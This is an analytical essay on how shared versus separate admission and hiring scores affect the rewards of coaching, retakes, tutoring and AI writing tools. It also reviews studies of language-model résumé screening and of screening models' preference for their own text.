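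In *Report From Working Group on the Role of Standardized Test Scores*, Cascio, Sacerdote and colleagues (2024) investigated whether making test scores optional at Dartmouth hurt disadvantaged applicants. Three of them later published a fuller analysis, *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants* (Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine, 2025). They compared applicants from 2017 and 2018, when Dartmouth required scores, with applicants from 2021 and 2022, when scores were optional. They counted applicants as less advantaged if they were the first in their family to attend college, lived in a neighborhood with below-median income, or attended one of the most disadvantaged fifth of American high schools.

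Under the optional policy, 46% of applicants (26,000 people) did not have their scores considered. About 5,000 of them had sent their scores to Dartmouth when they took the test and later asked the college not to use them. Admissions officers ignored those scores, but Sacerdote and colleagues could see them, so they could compare applicants with similar scores who had and had not let Dartmouth consider them.

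| Applicants who scored 1450–1490 | Admitted with score considered | Admitted with score withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Less advantaged | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| First in family to attend college | 8.1% | 2.8% |
| Not first in family to attend college | 3.6% | 2.6% |

Less advantaged applicants who scored 1420 or higher had an estimated 10.2% chance of admission if they submitted their scores and 2.9% if they withheld them. Cascio and colleagues estimated that about 1,000 less advantaged applicants a year scored above 1400 and withheld their scores. They suggest that Dartmouth knows the schools of more advantaged applicants better and can judge those applicants from their transcripts even without a score.

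The comparison is observational, so applicants who withheld a score may have had weaker applications in other respects than those who submitted the same score, or may have differed in ways that admissions officers notice. Sacerdote and colleagues also had to assume that the 5,000 people whose scores they could see were typical of everyone with similar scores and backgrounds who withheld them. The gap is large enough that withholding a good score probably harmed some applicants, but part of it may come from differences between the applicants.

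Less advantaged and more advantaged applicants with the same score submitted it at about the same rate, so the figures also do not show that richer families were better at deciding when to submit. With a score just above 1400, roughly half of each group submitted. But less advantaged applicants had more to gain from submitting such a score. In the years when everyone had to submit, Dartmouth admitted 8.0% of less advantaged applicants who scored 1400–1440, compared with 3.8% of more advantaged ones.

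Under the optional policy, disadvantaged applicants with lower scores did slightly better by withholding them. Sacerdote and colleagues think these students took some of the places that high scorers lost, and more advantaged applicants may have taken others. Avery, Shi and Magouirk (2025) looked beyond Dartmouth in *Test-Optional College Admissions*. They found that after tests became optional, elite colleges enrolled more students with high grades and lower scores, particularly first-generation and lower-income students, while more high scorers enrolled at less selective colleges. The policy could therefore help disadvantaged students as a group while hurting those with the highest scores.

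Applicants don't have to guess whether to submit test scores if a college requires them from everyone or ignores them. The most selective American colleges have largely returned to requiring scores. Columbia University announced in its *Update on Columbia College and Columbia Engineering Testing Policy* (2026) that applicants must submit an SAT or ACT score starting with the 2027–2028 cycle, though scores remain optional in 2026–2027. According to Higher Ed Dive, Columbia was the last Ivy League university to restore the requirement.

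The University of California still does not consider test scores at all, but *The UC got rid of the SAT in admissions* (Zinshteyn, 2026) reports that professors who find students unprepared want the test back. A review is due by June 2027, according to LAist's *A new review of the SAT at University of California is coming* (2026). Daily Bruin's *UC Regents hear research on standardized testing requirements, diversity* (2026) reports that researchers told the university's regents in November 2026 that UCLA and Berkeley had admitted a more diverse group of students since dropping the tests, but that students' readiness had declined.

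### Choosing a few applications under a shared score

Even if every college requires and uses the same score, applicants who can send only a few applications still have to decide where to send them. In the earlier example, 400 equally suitable applicants compete for 100 places at each of two colleges, A and B, and everyone prefers A. Both colleges use the same score. This time everyone sends one application, but half of the applicants know their score and both cutoffs in advance. Those applicants apply to A if they will get in and to B otherwise.

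If all the uninformed applicants apply to A, their chance of a place is 25%, compared with 75% for the informed half. These chances are the same as when half of the applicants could apply to both colleges and the rest applied only to A, so in this market knowing where to send one application is worth as much as being able to send two. If the uninformed applicants instead split evenly between the colleges, their chance is 44%, compared with 56% for the informed half, which again matches the chances of applicants who send one application and those who send two.

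A shared score makes this advantage easier to remove. If applicants learn their score before they apply and can predict the cutoffs, for example because the cutoffs change little from year to year, everyone can choose as well as the informed half. With separate scores, an applicant would need to know their score at every college, and many colleges do not produce one until they have read the application.

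If applicants do not know their score, they can lose more by choosing badly when colleges share a score. Suppose an applicant can send two applications. Selective colleges admit 30% of similar applicants, and a place at one is worth 100 to this applicant. Safer colleges admit 90%, and a place at one is worth 30. With a shared score, anyone who passes at one college also passes at every college that is no more selective.

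| Where the two applications go | Chance of a place, separate scores | Average value, separate scores | Chance of a place, shared score | Average value, shared score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two selective colleges | 51% | 51 | 30% | 30 |
| One selective, one safer | 93% | 49 | 90% | 48 |
| Two safer colleges | 99% | 30 | 90% | 27 |

When colleges score applicants separately, applying to two selective colleges is a reasonable gamble, and on average slightly better than applying to a mixture. When colleges share a score, it is worth less than two-thirds as much as a mixture, because the second application only repeats the first. Applicants with a good counselor are more likely to know this. The table holds admission rates fixed to isolate the effect of where students apply, although a real change in scoring would also move the cutoffs.

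Limits on the number of choices cause the same problem in central assignment. Che and colleagues describe how students in New York City could apply to only five of more than 600 high school programs before the city reformed admissions in 2004. Babaioff and colleagues note that even deferred acceptance becomes open to manipulation when a limit on the list prevents families from stating all their preferences. If Ben's parents could list only one school, they would have to know to choose South, because listing North, their true favorite, would leave him without a place.

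### What each rule can remove

A shared score and a strategy-proof assignment procedure remove different advantages of knowing where and how to apply. Deferred acceptance protects Ben whether or not the schools share a score, and a shared score does not help him under the Boston mechanism. But deferred acceptance would not help a student who had prepared only for the SAT get into a college that accepted only the ACT. A common standard would let that student apply to every college.

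| Rules | Know-how that still pays |
|---|---|
| Separate standards, direct applications | Which institutions are easier, which favor one's strengths, and where to send a few applications |
| Shared score, direct applications | Where to send a few applications |
| Shared score, Boston mechanism | Which school to list first |
| Separate standards, deferred acceptance with unlimited lists | Which standards to prepare for |
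| Shared score, deferred acceptance with short lists | Which schools to include |
| Shared score, deferred acceptance with unlimited lists | Which schools would suit the applicant |

Without central assignment, institutions may also have reason to stop following a shared score. Che and colleagues describe a model in which two schools each have one place and can make only one round of offers. Both rank the same two students in the same order, and each student is equally likely to prefer either school. If both schools make an offer to the stronger student, one of them will be left with an empty place. If each school values the stronger student at 10 and the weaker one at 8, then in one equilibrium each makes its offer to the stronger student only two thirds of the time. A school might choose which student gets its offer by using a measure of merit that it does not really care about. Applicants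 would then gain from knowing which school was using which measure, even though both schools started with the same score.

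## How a single score changes the reward for raising it

When every institution uses the same score, applicants gain less from knowing where to apply, but anything that raises their score helps them everywhere. Sharing a score therefore changes how much applicants benefit from becoming more suitable or gaming the test, and how many have the means to do either.

### How a scoring rule directs effort

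Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, modeled the choice between real improvement and gaming. In their model, a person has a fixed amount of effort to divide among several activities. The evaluator cannot see the effort, only measures such as test results. If x_j is the effort spent on activity j, and α_ji is how strongly that activity affects measure i, then the measure is

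F_i = f_i(Σ_j α_ji x_j)

where f_i always rises with effort, though it may rise more slowly as effort grows. The evaluator combines the measures into one score, and the person divides their effort in whatever way makes that score highest.

Their example is a class with a test and homework. A student can cheat on the test, copy homework answers from the internet, or study, which helps with both. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework, and an hour of studying adds 2 points to each. If only the test counts, cheating raises the grade more than studying. If the test and homework count equally, an hour of cheating adds 1.5 points to the grade and an hour of studying adds 2. With these numbers, studying is the best choice as long as the test makes up between one third and two thirds of the grade.

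The student would need 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, 80 minutes in all, to match an hour of studying. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, the same results would take only 48 minutes. The student could then replace any amount of studying and have time to spare, so no choice of weights would make studying worthwhile. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved more generally that if other activities can replace an hour of the desired effort in less than an hour, no scoring rule that rewards better results can induce that effort. Otherwise, a simple weighted sum of the measures is enough to induce it.

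Kleinberg and Raghavan doubt that an evaluator can solve the problem by keeping the rule secret. People can work out much of the rule from the decisions they observe, and secrecy gives an advantage to insiders who know how the system works.

The teacher in this example combines two measures, whereas institutions with separate tests do not. An applicant to those institutions needs only one offer, so only their best result matters. If test results involved no luck, coaching for a single test would raise the best result more than studying would, as it does when there is only one test. Studying can help more under separate tests because results are partly luck, and a more suitable applicant has a better chance on every test.

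### One test or ten

Suppose an applicant applies to ten institutions, each with its own test, and has a 10% chance of passing each one. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one place is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Suppose instead that the ten institutions share one test, and the applicant has a 65% chance of passing it.

The applicant has time for either general study or coaching. General study raises the chance of passing each test by 5 percentage points. Coaching in the tricks of one test, assumed here to be pure gaming, raises the chance of passing that test by 20 percentage points and doesn't help with the others. Only this applicant prepares, so the cutoffs stay the same.

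| Preparation | Chance of a place, ten separate tests | Chance of a place, one shared test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 65% |
| General study | 80% | 70% |
| Coaching for one test | 73% | 85% |

With separate tests, general study raises the chance of passing at least one to 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80%, and coaching raises it to 1 − 0.7 × 0.9^9, or about 73%. Coaching adds 20 points on one test, but that matters only if the applicant fails the other nine, which happens about 39% of the time, so the overall chance rises by only about 8 points. On the shared test, coaching adds the full 20 points.

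The table assumes that preparation adds the same number of percentage points to any chance of passing, but the same rise in score usually makes more difference to someone with a 65% chance than to someone with a 10% chance. If errors are normally distributed, the score gains in the separate-test column would raise the chance of passing the shared test to about 74% with general study and 87% with coaching, so coaching would still help more.

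Hedden and Raghavan point out that gaming can also be the better choice under polyculture if an applicant concentrates on one firm's algorithm. In the example, this happens once coaching raises the applicant's chance on that firm's test above about 49%, which requires raising the score about five times as much as general study does. On a shared test, coaching only has to raise the score more than general study does.

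The benefit of coaching also depends on the number of separate tests. If an applicant has a 10% chance on each test and coaching raises it to 30% on one of them, coaching helps more than general study when there are four tests or fewer, and less when there are five or more. A market with a few different scores can therefore reward gaming much as a market with one score does.

All of this describes an applicant who prepares once. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) models people who are tested repeatedly, moving up to harder levels when they pass and down when they fail. Improvement and gaming raise the score equally, but gaming costs less, so people always game in a single round. Over many rounds, improvement has the advantage that a share γ of a person's skill survives to the next round. If the person values a reward in the next round at β times one today,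 the long-run cost of improvement is (1 − βγ) times its immediate cost. If this is still more than the cost of gaming, no series of tests can induce improvement.

When β and γ are both 0.9, this rules out improvement only if it costs more than about five times as much as gaming. When β is 0.5, the limit falls to 1.8 times. Someone who urgently needs a job may have to discount the future heavily, and so may be more likely to game. A series of tests is not enough in itself, either. A companion paper, *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026), notes that under some rules completely unqualified people can reach very high levels by gaming.

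### Who can afford to prepare

Suppose coaching costs c per test. Full preparation then costs 10c for ten separate tests but only c for one shared test. Sharing a test lowers the price for everyone, but this helps only people who can afford c.

To see the effect on the gap, suppose that all applicants are equally suitable, half are well-resourced, and there are places for 65% of all applicants. Everyone applies to all ten institutions, and errors are normally distributed. Coaching raises a score by the same amount as before, enough to turn a 10% chance into a 30% chance if the cutoff does not move. Here the cutoffs move because whole groups of applicants prepare while the number of places stays the same.

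| Tests each group can afford to prepare for | Separate tests: well-resourced | Separate tests: poorly resourced | Shared test: well-resourced | Shared test: poorly resourced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-resourced ten, poorly resourced one | 85% | 45% | 65% | 65% |
| Well-resourced ten, poorly resourced none | 88% | 42% | 79% | 51% |
| Well-resourced one, poorly resourced none | 69% | 61% | 79% | 51% |

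If poorly resourced applicants can afford to prepare once, sharing the test closes a gap of 40 percentage points. Everyone then pays c for the same 65% chance they would have had if nobody had prepared, but anyone who stopped paying would have a lower chance than the rest.

If poorly resourced applicants cannot afford to prepare at all, a shared test lets well-resourced applicants gain an edge at all ten institutions by paying to prepare once. This widens the gap between the groups if the well-resourced would otherwise have prepared for four or fewer separate tests, and narrows it if they would have prepared for five or more. If they would have prepared for only one, the gap grows from 8 points to more than 25. If they would have prepared for all ten, it shrinks from more than 45 points to the same level.

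Real tests overlap, so preparing for one often helps with others. If coaching for one test worked equally well on all ten, anyone who could afford c would be fully prepared under either system. Sharing would then not change the gap between people who could pay c once and people who could pay it ten times. It would still help people who could not pay at all, because without it they would compete against applicants fully prepared for ten separate tests.

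### When gaming costs some people more

In these examples, coaching has the same price for everyone. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) studies what happens when gaming a score is a greater burden for one group than for another. This burden includes effort and access to information, as well as how much a given expense hurts the person who pays it. In the paper's model, an institution publishes a cutoff, and applicants who fall short game the score if doing so gets them accepted and the burden is no greater than the value of acceptance to them.

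Suppose the suitable applicants are those who would score at least 60 without gaming. Well-resourced applicants are willing to game their scores by up to 20 points, and poorly resourced applicants by up to 10. A cutoff of 80 would admit exactly the suitable people among the well-resourced, and a cutoff of 70 would do the same among the poorly resourced. With a compromise cutoff of 75 for everyone, well-resourced applicants get in if they would score at least 55 without gaming, while poorly resourced applicants need 65.

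Hu and colleagues proved that every sensible cutoff lies in this range, so the institution's errors always favor the same group. It accepts some unsuitable people who can game the score easily and rejects some suitable people who cannot. The result also holds for rules that combine several measures, if the money or effort needed for gaming rises in proportion to the points gained.

Subsidizing preparation for poorly resourced applicants may not help them. Suppose an institution sets the cutoff at 70 because it most wants to avoid missing suitable people. It then offers a subsidy that lets poorly resourced applicants gain 15 points for what 10 used to cost. The institution can now raise the cutoff to 75 without rejecting anyone suitable, and it accepts fewer unsuitable people from the well-resourced group, but the poorly resourced group gains no places. Someone with an honest score of 70,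 who used to get in without gaming, now has to pay for another 5 points. Hu and colleagues proved that a subsidy can leave both groups worse off in this way while the institution gains.

The institution in this example could avoid all these errors with a cutoff of 80 for one group and 70 for the other. Hu and colleagues exclude this option because institutions can rarely apply different rules to different groups, especially when the law protects group membership. For cases where institutions can, *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) derives bounds on the remaining difference in costs between the groups.

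Even suitable applicants who get in may have to pay different amounts. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define the social burden of a rule as the average cost that suitable people must pay to get accepted. If two groups have the same distribution of honest results, but raising a score costs one group κ times as much as the other, the difference in their burdens is

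(κ − 1) × the burden on the group with lower costs

Suppose suitable well-resourced applicants have to spend an average of $200 to meet an institution's cutoff, and the same gains cost poorly resourced applicants three times as much, or $600. If the institution raises its cutoff to guard against gaming, and these averages rise to $300 and $900, the difference grows from $400 to $600. Milli and colleagues proved that raising the cutoff never shrinks this difference.

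Milli and colleagues also examined 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. Assuming each extra point is equally hard for everyone to gain, they calculated that a higher cutoff would increase the burden on creditworthy Black borrowers more than on creditworthy white borrowers. If raising a score is also harder for Black borrowers, the difference would be larger still.

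Each of these models describes one decision rule, so none compares a shared score with separate ones. Unequal costs of gaming can distort either system. But with a shared score, a well-resourced applicant slightly below the standard needs to game only one test to pass everywhere. A suitable applicant who lacks the resources to game it has no other test where an error might work in their favor.

### When more depends on one score

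Using a score for more decisions can also change what it measures. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, describe people who differ both in the score they would get without gaming and in their ability to game. In their model, a person's score is

x = η + mβγ

where η is the score without gaming, γ is gaming ability, β is how strongly decisions depend on the score, and m is how easy the score is to manipulate. If everyone had the same γ, all scores would rise equally and the ranking would not change. Because people differ in γ, a high score can come from either a strong applicant or a good gamer.

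Suppose that η and γ are unrelated, and that gaming adds one tenth as much variance to the scores as differences in η do. Gaming then accounts for about 9% of the total variance. If decisions come to depend twice as strongly on the score, everyone games twice as much and the variance due to gaming quadruples, so its share rises to about 29%. If the ability to game depends on money, the score also becomes more closely correlated with applicants' money.

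*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that people's actions can become less informative to existing observers when more observers can see them. If a tenth college adopts a score that nine others already use, applicants have more reason to game it, and the nine may learn less from it.

An institution can reduce gaming by giving the score less weight, but it has to commit to doing so. In one of Frankel and Kartik's examples, an institution unaware of gaming gives applicants 1 point of credit for each point of score. If it keeps adjusting the credit as applicants respond, the credit settles at 0.7. The institution would make more accurate decisions if it committed to 0.6, because people would then game less. But a weight of 0.75 would then fit the new data better, and the institution would have to stay at 0.6 anyway.

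Competing colleges cannot easily show this restraint, because any college that makes full use of test scores gains an edge over the others. Frankel and Kartik suggest that government intervention or collusion could make the restraint possible. A company that supplies a shared score could do something similar by building the restraint into the score. However, if colleges have a fixed number of places and no other information about applicants, ranking applicants by a flattened score selects the same people as ranking them by the original. To give the score less weight, the colleges would need to use other information or choose partly at random.

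### Averaging several tests

Hedden and Raghavan suggest that a monoculture could discourage gaming by giving each applicant the average of the scores from many different algorithms. With ten algorithms, coaching aimed at one raises the average by only a tenth of what it adds to that algorithm's score, while genuine improvement raises all ten scores and so has its full effect on the average.

In the earlier example, the applicant starts with a 65% chance. If all ten institutions use the average of ten tests with independent, normally distributed errors, general study raises the chance to about 88%, and coaching for one test raises it to about 73%. With a single shared test, the same score gains raised it to about 74% for general study and 87% for coaching. General study raises the chance more under averaging than under ten separate tests because many of the errors cancel out. If the shared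 score were instead the highest of the ten results, coaching for one test would raise the chance exactly as much as it does when the tests are separate.

Averaging does much less to deter people who can afford to prepare for all ten tests. Full preparation still costs 10c, and luck obscures less of its effect. If all applicants are equally suitable, but well-resourced ones prepare for ten tests and poorly resourced ones for one, their chances with an averaged score are about 96% and 34%. The gap is more than 60 percentage points, compared with 40 under separate tests and zero under a single shared test. These figures are extreme because the applicants differ only in preparation and luck. But they show that the same rule can make gaming less worthwhile for someone on a small budget and more worthwhile for someone on a large one.

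When people can manipulate the results that go into a score, a plain average is usually not the most accurate way to combine them. In *Scoring Strategic Agents*, Ball (2019) worked out the best weights for a company combining several measures into one score, as FICO does for American lenders. The best score gives some measures less weight than their predictive value would justify, to discourage manipulation, and gives others more weight so that the score remains correct on average. Other things being equal, a measure should lose more weight when people differ more in their ability to manipulate it. Ball's aim is accuracy, but this rule would also make a score rely less on tests for which only some applicants can afford coaching.

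Running all the tests also costs money. Hedden and Raghavan imagine one algorithm that uses a personality assessment and another that uses applicants' social media. A central designer who already uses one of these measures may not find it worth paying for the other. Each measure the designer leaves out makes coaching for the remaining ones more worthwhile.

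## What coaching and AI writing tools buy in practice

A shared score makes preparation more valuable, but the value depends on how many points preparation adds. SAT coaching adds fewer than its sellers often suggest. In 2009 Derek Briggs reviewed the research for the National Association for College Admission Counseling and put the average gain at around 30 points on the combined math and reading score, which ranges from 400 to 1600. A gain of that size matters mainly to applicants near a cutoff.

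Free preparation has made some of this help available to everyone. Khan Academy, a nonprofit, and the College Board, which owns the SAT, have offered official practice for the test online since 2015. The College Board reported in 2017 that students who practiced there for 20 hours gained an average of 115 points from the preliminary test to the SAT, compared with about 60 for students who did not use the site. Students chose how much to practice, so part of the difference probably reflects motivation. Richer students can use the site too, and the comparison does not show whether the gap between rich and poor has narrowed.

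### Paying to take the test again

Students can also raise their SAT scores by retaking the test. *Data Mining the University* (2010) examined about 8,000 students at one university, roughly 3,200 of whom had taken the SAT more than once. Retaking it improved scores by an average of only 20 to 30 points per section, and some of that improvement is luck, because the study compared students' best scores with their average and lowest ones.

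Students with better-educated parents are more likely to retake the SAT, even though the testing companies subsidize low-income students. *Best vs. All* (2021) reports that 36% of students whose parents had not attended college retook the test, compared with 62% of students with a parent educated beyond a bachelor's degree. If a retake raises a student's combined score on the two sections by 40 to 60 points, this difference in retake rates adds only about 10 to 16 points to the gap between the two groups' average scores.

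The value of a retake also depends on how colleges combine the results. A college with a single-sitting rule counts the best complete attempt, while one that superscores adds the best math and verbal scores, even from different days. Suppose chance variation in each section score has a standard deviation of 30 points, and a student learns nothing between attempts. Taking the test twice then adds an average of 24 points under the single-sitting rule and 34 under superscoring. Taking it three times adds 36 and 51 points, respectively. A student who can pay for two retakes may therefore gain as much from luck as from an average coaching course.

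*Effort Matters in Score-Based Admissions* (Ling, Sen and Ziani, 2026) models how students respond to superscoring and single-sitting rules when money lowers the cost of both studying and retaking. Superscoring favors students who can afford another attempt. It also lets a student who was lucky in math the first time put all further effort into the verbal section. But the single-sitting rule also burdens poorer students, because they have to prepare for both sections at once. Ling and colleagues conclude that neither rule is better in every respect.

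A college can reduce the advantage by requiring all of an applicant's scores and using more than the best one. A testing company can limit retakes, as pymetrics does with its games.

### Tutoring in South Korea

Universities across South Korea use a national exam, the College Scholastic Ability Test, although they also admit many students on their school records. The country also has a very large tutoring industry. According to The Financial News' *Households Earning 8 Million Won a Month Spend 662,000 Won* (2026), families spent 27.5 trillion won on private education for schoolchildren in 2025, and 75.7% of students took part.

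Families earning less than 3 million won a month spent an average of 192,000 won a month per student on tutoring. Those earning between 5 and 6 million spent 405,000, and those earning 8 million or more spent 662,000. Participation was 52.8% in the lowest group and 84.9% in the highest. Dividing spending by participation gives about 364,000 won per tutored student in the lowest group and 780,000 in the highest. Richer families are therefore more likely to buy tutoring and spend about twice as much when they do. Edaily's *경쟁 뒤처질까 불안한 부모들…천정부지 사교육비 낳았다* (2026) reports a state research institute's finding that parents who worry more about competition tend to buy costlier tutoring rather than more hours of it.

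Families can also pay for another attempt at the exam. One person told Asia Business Daily that a repeat year of preparation can cost up to 50 million won, more than 16 months' income for a household earning 3 million won a month.

Total spending fell by 5.7% in 2025, after four record years. Asia Business Daily reports that the education ministry partly credited public after-school programs and lectures from EBS, the educational broadcaster. There were fewer students, but spending per student also fell, by 3.5%. Participation in tutoring fell by 5.3 percentage points in the lowest income group and by 2.6 points in the highest, so the decline did not narrow the gap in its use between rich and poor. The decline may not have lasted, since The Korea Daily's *Private Education Costs* (November 2026) reported that education costs for households with unmarried children had risen by 7.1% while their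 disposable income had fallen by 2.9%.

These figures measure what families pay, but not how many points the tutoring adds or how much of it leaves students better educated. They also don't establish that the national exam causes the spending. Korean job seekers pay for coaching too, although employers make their own hiring decisions. Asia Business Daily's *Young People Burdened by Private Employment Education* (2026) describes a survey of 565 young people who spent an average of 3.6 million won a year preparing for job applications. More than six in ten said the expense had caused them financial difficulty.

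### A better writing tool for half the applicants

A polished job application used to require skill, time or a paid editor. A language model can now produce one in seconds, which might make applicants more equal. But some models write better applications than others, and some cost more.

Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Two Tickets are Better than One*, tested what happens when only some applicants have a strong model. They scored 520 résumés from technology workers, half designers and half project managers, against one advertisement for a designer and one for a project manager. Applicants counted as qualified if they worked in the advertised occupation. The scoring program, Resume Matcher, is open source and compares the words in a résumé with those in the advertisement.

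Half of the applicants, chosen at random, could use GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, to improve their résumés. The others had a weaker OpenAI model or none. Everyone submitted the original or edited version, whichever scored higher. The employer then chose a cutoff that let through as many qualified people as possible while keeping out unqualified ones.

| Tool available to the other half | Job | Gap among qualified applicants | Gap with the proposed remedy |
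|---|---|---|---|
| None | Project manager | 10 points | 5 points |
| None | Designer | 27 points | 1 point |
| GPT-3.5 | Project manager | 9 points | 8 points |
| GPT-3.5 | Designer | 15 points | 8 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | Project manager | 4 points | 3 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | Designer | 0 points | −1 point |

The share of qualified applicants who passed differed by 27 percentage points between the half given the better tool and the other half. Because the better tool was assigned at random, this difference directly measures the gap at equal suitability. It is large, given that only 22% of all qualified designers passed.

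The last two rows support the view that cheap tools equalize applicants. When Cohen and colleagues submitted their paper, OpenAI offered GPT-4o-mini for free, and people who used it did almost as well as those who used GPT-4o. A few months earlier the free model was GPT-3.5, which left a much larger gap. The gap between applicants can therefore change whenever a company changes which model it offers for free.

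Cohen and colleagues propose that the employer rewrite every résumé it receives with its own model, score both versions and count the higher score. This gives each applicant two chances to pass. Suppose an applicant's original résumé would fail, but would pass 60% of the time after editing with a strong model and 20% of the time after editing with a weak one. If the employer's rewrite independently passes 50% of the time, an applicant with the strong model fails only when both versions fail, which happens 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the time. An applicant with the weak model fails 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the time. Their chances of passing rise to 80% and 60%, and the gap falls from 40 points to 20.

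Cohen and colleagues proved that the remedy never widens the gap if the cutoff stays the same. They also showed that the cutoff stays the same under the objective they assume for the employer, as long as the employer's model is no better than the best one applicants have. An employer with a fixed number of interviews has to raise the cutoff because more people pass, so the first result doesn't cover that case. In theory, repeating the rewriting many times makes the remaining difference between the groups vanish, provided the employer's model is at least as good as any applicant's.

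The experiment is an imperfect guide to real hiring. Resume Matcher is a simple word-matching tool, and a job title is a rough measure of whether someone is qualified. Cohen and colleagues also told the models not to add facts, an instruction a real applicant might leave out.

### How much the application letter counts

Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, compared a wider range of tools. They had eleven models write a cover letter for each of 50 candidates in each of ten jobs. Nine of the models then scored the applications from 1 to 10, producing 414,000 evaluations. The other two are small models that a person can run on a laptop for free.

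When the screeners saw only the letters, those written by the best model scored on average 0.45 points above the candidate's own average, and those written by the worst scored 0.53 below it. The small free models were among the least successful. When the screeners also saw the CV, the best model's advantage shrank to 0.12 points. Applicants therefore have much less reason to pay for a better writing tool when an employer looks at more than the letter.

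The difference in tools still had some effect. In the worst case, strong candidates used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, and weaker candidates used DeepSeek V3.2. This difference pushed about two of every 25 strong candidates out of the top half. Random variation in the scores displaced another two even when everyone used the same tool.

Pagan and colleagues argue that this harms poorer applicants, who cannot pay for commercial models, but that overstates how limited their choices are. Many people without a subscription can use a company's free chatbot, and few would set up a model on their own laptop. Price was also a poor guide to quality, since GPT-4o-mini wrote the second-best letters when the screeners saw only the letters, ahead of the newer GPT-5-mini. The results show that tools differ, but not that richer applicants consistently have the better ones. The candidates had also never applied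 for these jobs, so their letters may differ from those of people who chose a job because it suited them.

### Screening models that favor their own text

An applicant can also gain by using the same model as the employer. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were widely used. They had each of nine models write a new opening summary from the rest of the résumé. Each model then compared only its own summary with the human one and chose the stronger.

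After adjusting for features such as length, tone and vocabulary, Xu and colleagues found that the larger models favored their own summaries over human-written ones by 67 to 82 percentage points. An 82-point gap means a model chooses its own summary 91% of the time and the human-written one 9%. The three models they checked against human judges kept choosing their own summaries even when the judges thought the human-written one was better.

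To see how this might affect hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Each pool contained five human-written résumés and the same five with summaries written by the screening model, and the model chose four of the ten. Applicants who used the screening model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The effect was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting.

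Models had a much weaker preference for their own summaries over those of other models. After the same adjustments, DeepSeek-V3 favored its own summaries over those of two rivals by 12 and 15.5 points, while GPT-4o favored DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own. When Xu and colleagues used human judgments of quality instead, they found no statistically significant self-preference between models. Applicants who use no AI at all therefore have the most to lose. If almost everyone uses some model, most of the advantage in these simulations disappears.

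Simple changes to the screening also reduced self-preference. Telling GPT-4o to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the summary reduced its preference from 82 points to 61. Having it vote with two small models that showed little self-preference reduced the figure to 30. Voting works similarly to Hedden and Raghavan's proposal to average many algorithms.

Small models may, however, be worse at identifying the more qualified candidate. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of résumés in which one candidate was clearly more qualified. Larger, newer models were generally better at choosing that candidate, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 96% of pairs. When two candidates had the same qualifications but their résumés differed in wording and demographic cues, models often chose one instead of declaring a tie. Even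 an accurate screening model can therefore choose between equally qualified people based on irrelevant details.

### When everyone can write a good letter

If AI makes good writing common, employers may start to judge applicants on something else. In April 2023 Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short online jobs, added a tool that writes a cover letter for each job. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied its effects using more than 5 million applications. The tool made letters fit the job descriptions more closely, and workers whose letters had been more generic improved the most. It may also have raised workers' chances of hearing back from an employer by about 5%, although that estimate is not robust.

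Employers soon paid less attention to the letters. The correlation between a well-tailored letter and a reply fell by 52%, while the correlation between a worker's reputation on the site and a reply rose by 22%. This shift favors established workers over newcomers, who may write equally good letters but have no record on the site. Good writers also kept some of their advantage. They spent longer editing the tool's drafts, and more editing was associated with more job offers.

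Only members on plans that cost at least $8.95 a month could use the tool. Whether or not they used it, those members could also send 100 or more applications a month, compared with 6 for free members.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from the same site to estimate what would happen if employers could learn nothing about workers' ability from their letters. In their model, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Before AI, writing a letter for a particular job took effort, and more able workers were more willing to make that effort. Employers could learn very little about this ability from the rest of a worker's profile.

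Galdin and Silbert found that making applicants look equal can make selection less accurate. They measured ability, not wealth, so their result does not show whether rich or poor workers lose more. An able person without a prestigious degree or a long work history may have relied most on a good letter.

### One screening model or several

The SAT and Korea's national exam produce shared scores, but the figures on coaching and tutoring don't compare them with a similar system of separate tests. In the Freelancer.com studies, human employers made separate decisions. Cohen and colleagues and Xu and colleagues each examined one screen at a time. Their results could apply to any employer that uses a similar tool, whether or not other employers use it too.

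Pagan and colleagues offer the best indication of what happens across employers, because they had nine screening models score the same letters. The models' rankings of the writing tools had an average correlation of 0.63 when the models scored the letters alone and 0.27 when they scored them with the CV. A tool whose letters score well with one screening model will therefore often do well with another, and an applicant who pays for it can benefit at many employers even if those employers do not share a score.

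The effect is different when a screening model gives higher scores to text it generated. Suppose two employers use different screening models, and each interviews half of its applicants. All applicants are equally suitable, apply to both employers and have the writing tool that matches the first employer's model. Only well-resourced applicants also have the tool that matches the second. Everyone has a 50% chance of an interview at the first employer. At the second, well-resourced applicants have a 60% chance and the rest have a 40% chance. If the two models' errors are independent, well-resourced applicants have an 80% chance of at least one interview, and the others have a 70% chance.

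If both employers adopt the first screen and make identical decisions, everyone has a 50% chance and the gap disappears. If both adopt the second, the chances are 60% and 40%, and the gap doubles from 10 points to 20. In this example, sharing a screen helps poorer applicants only if the screen favors text from a tool they can use.

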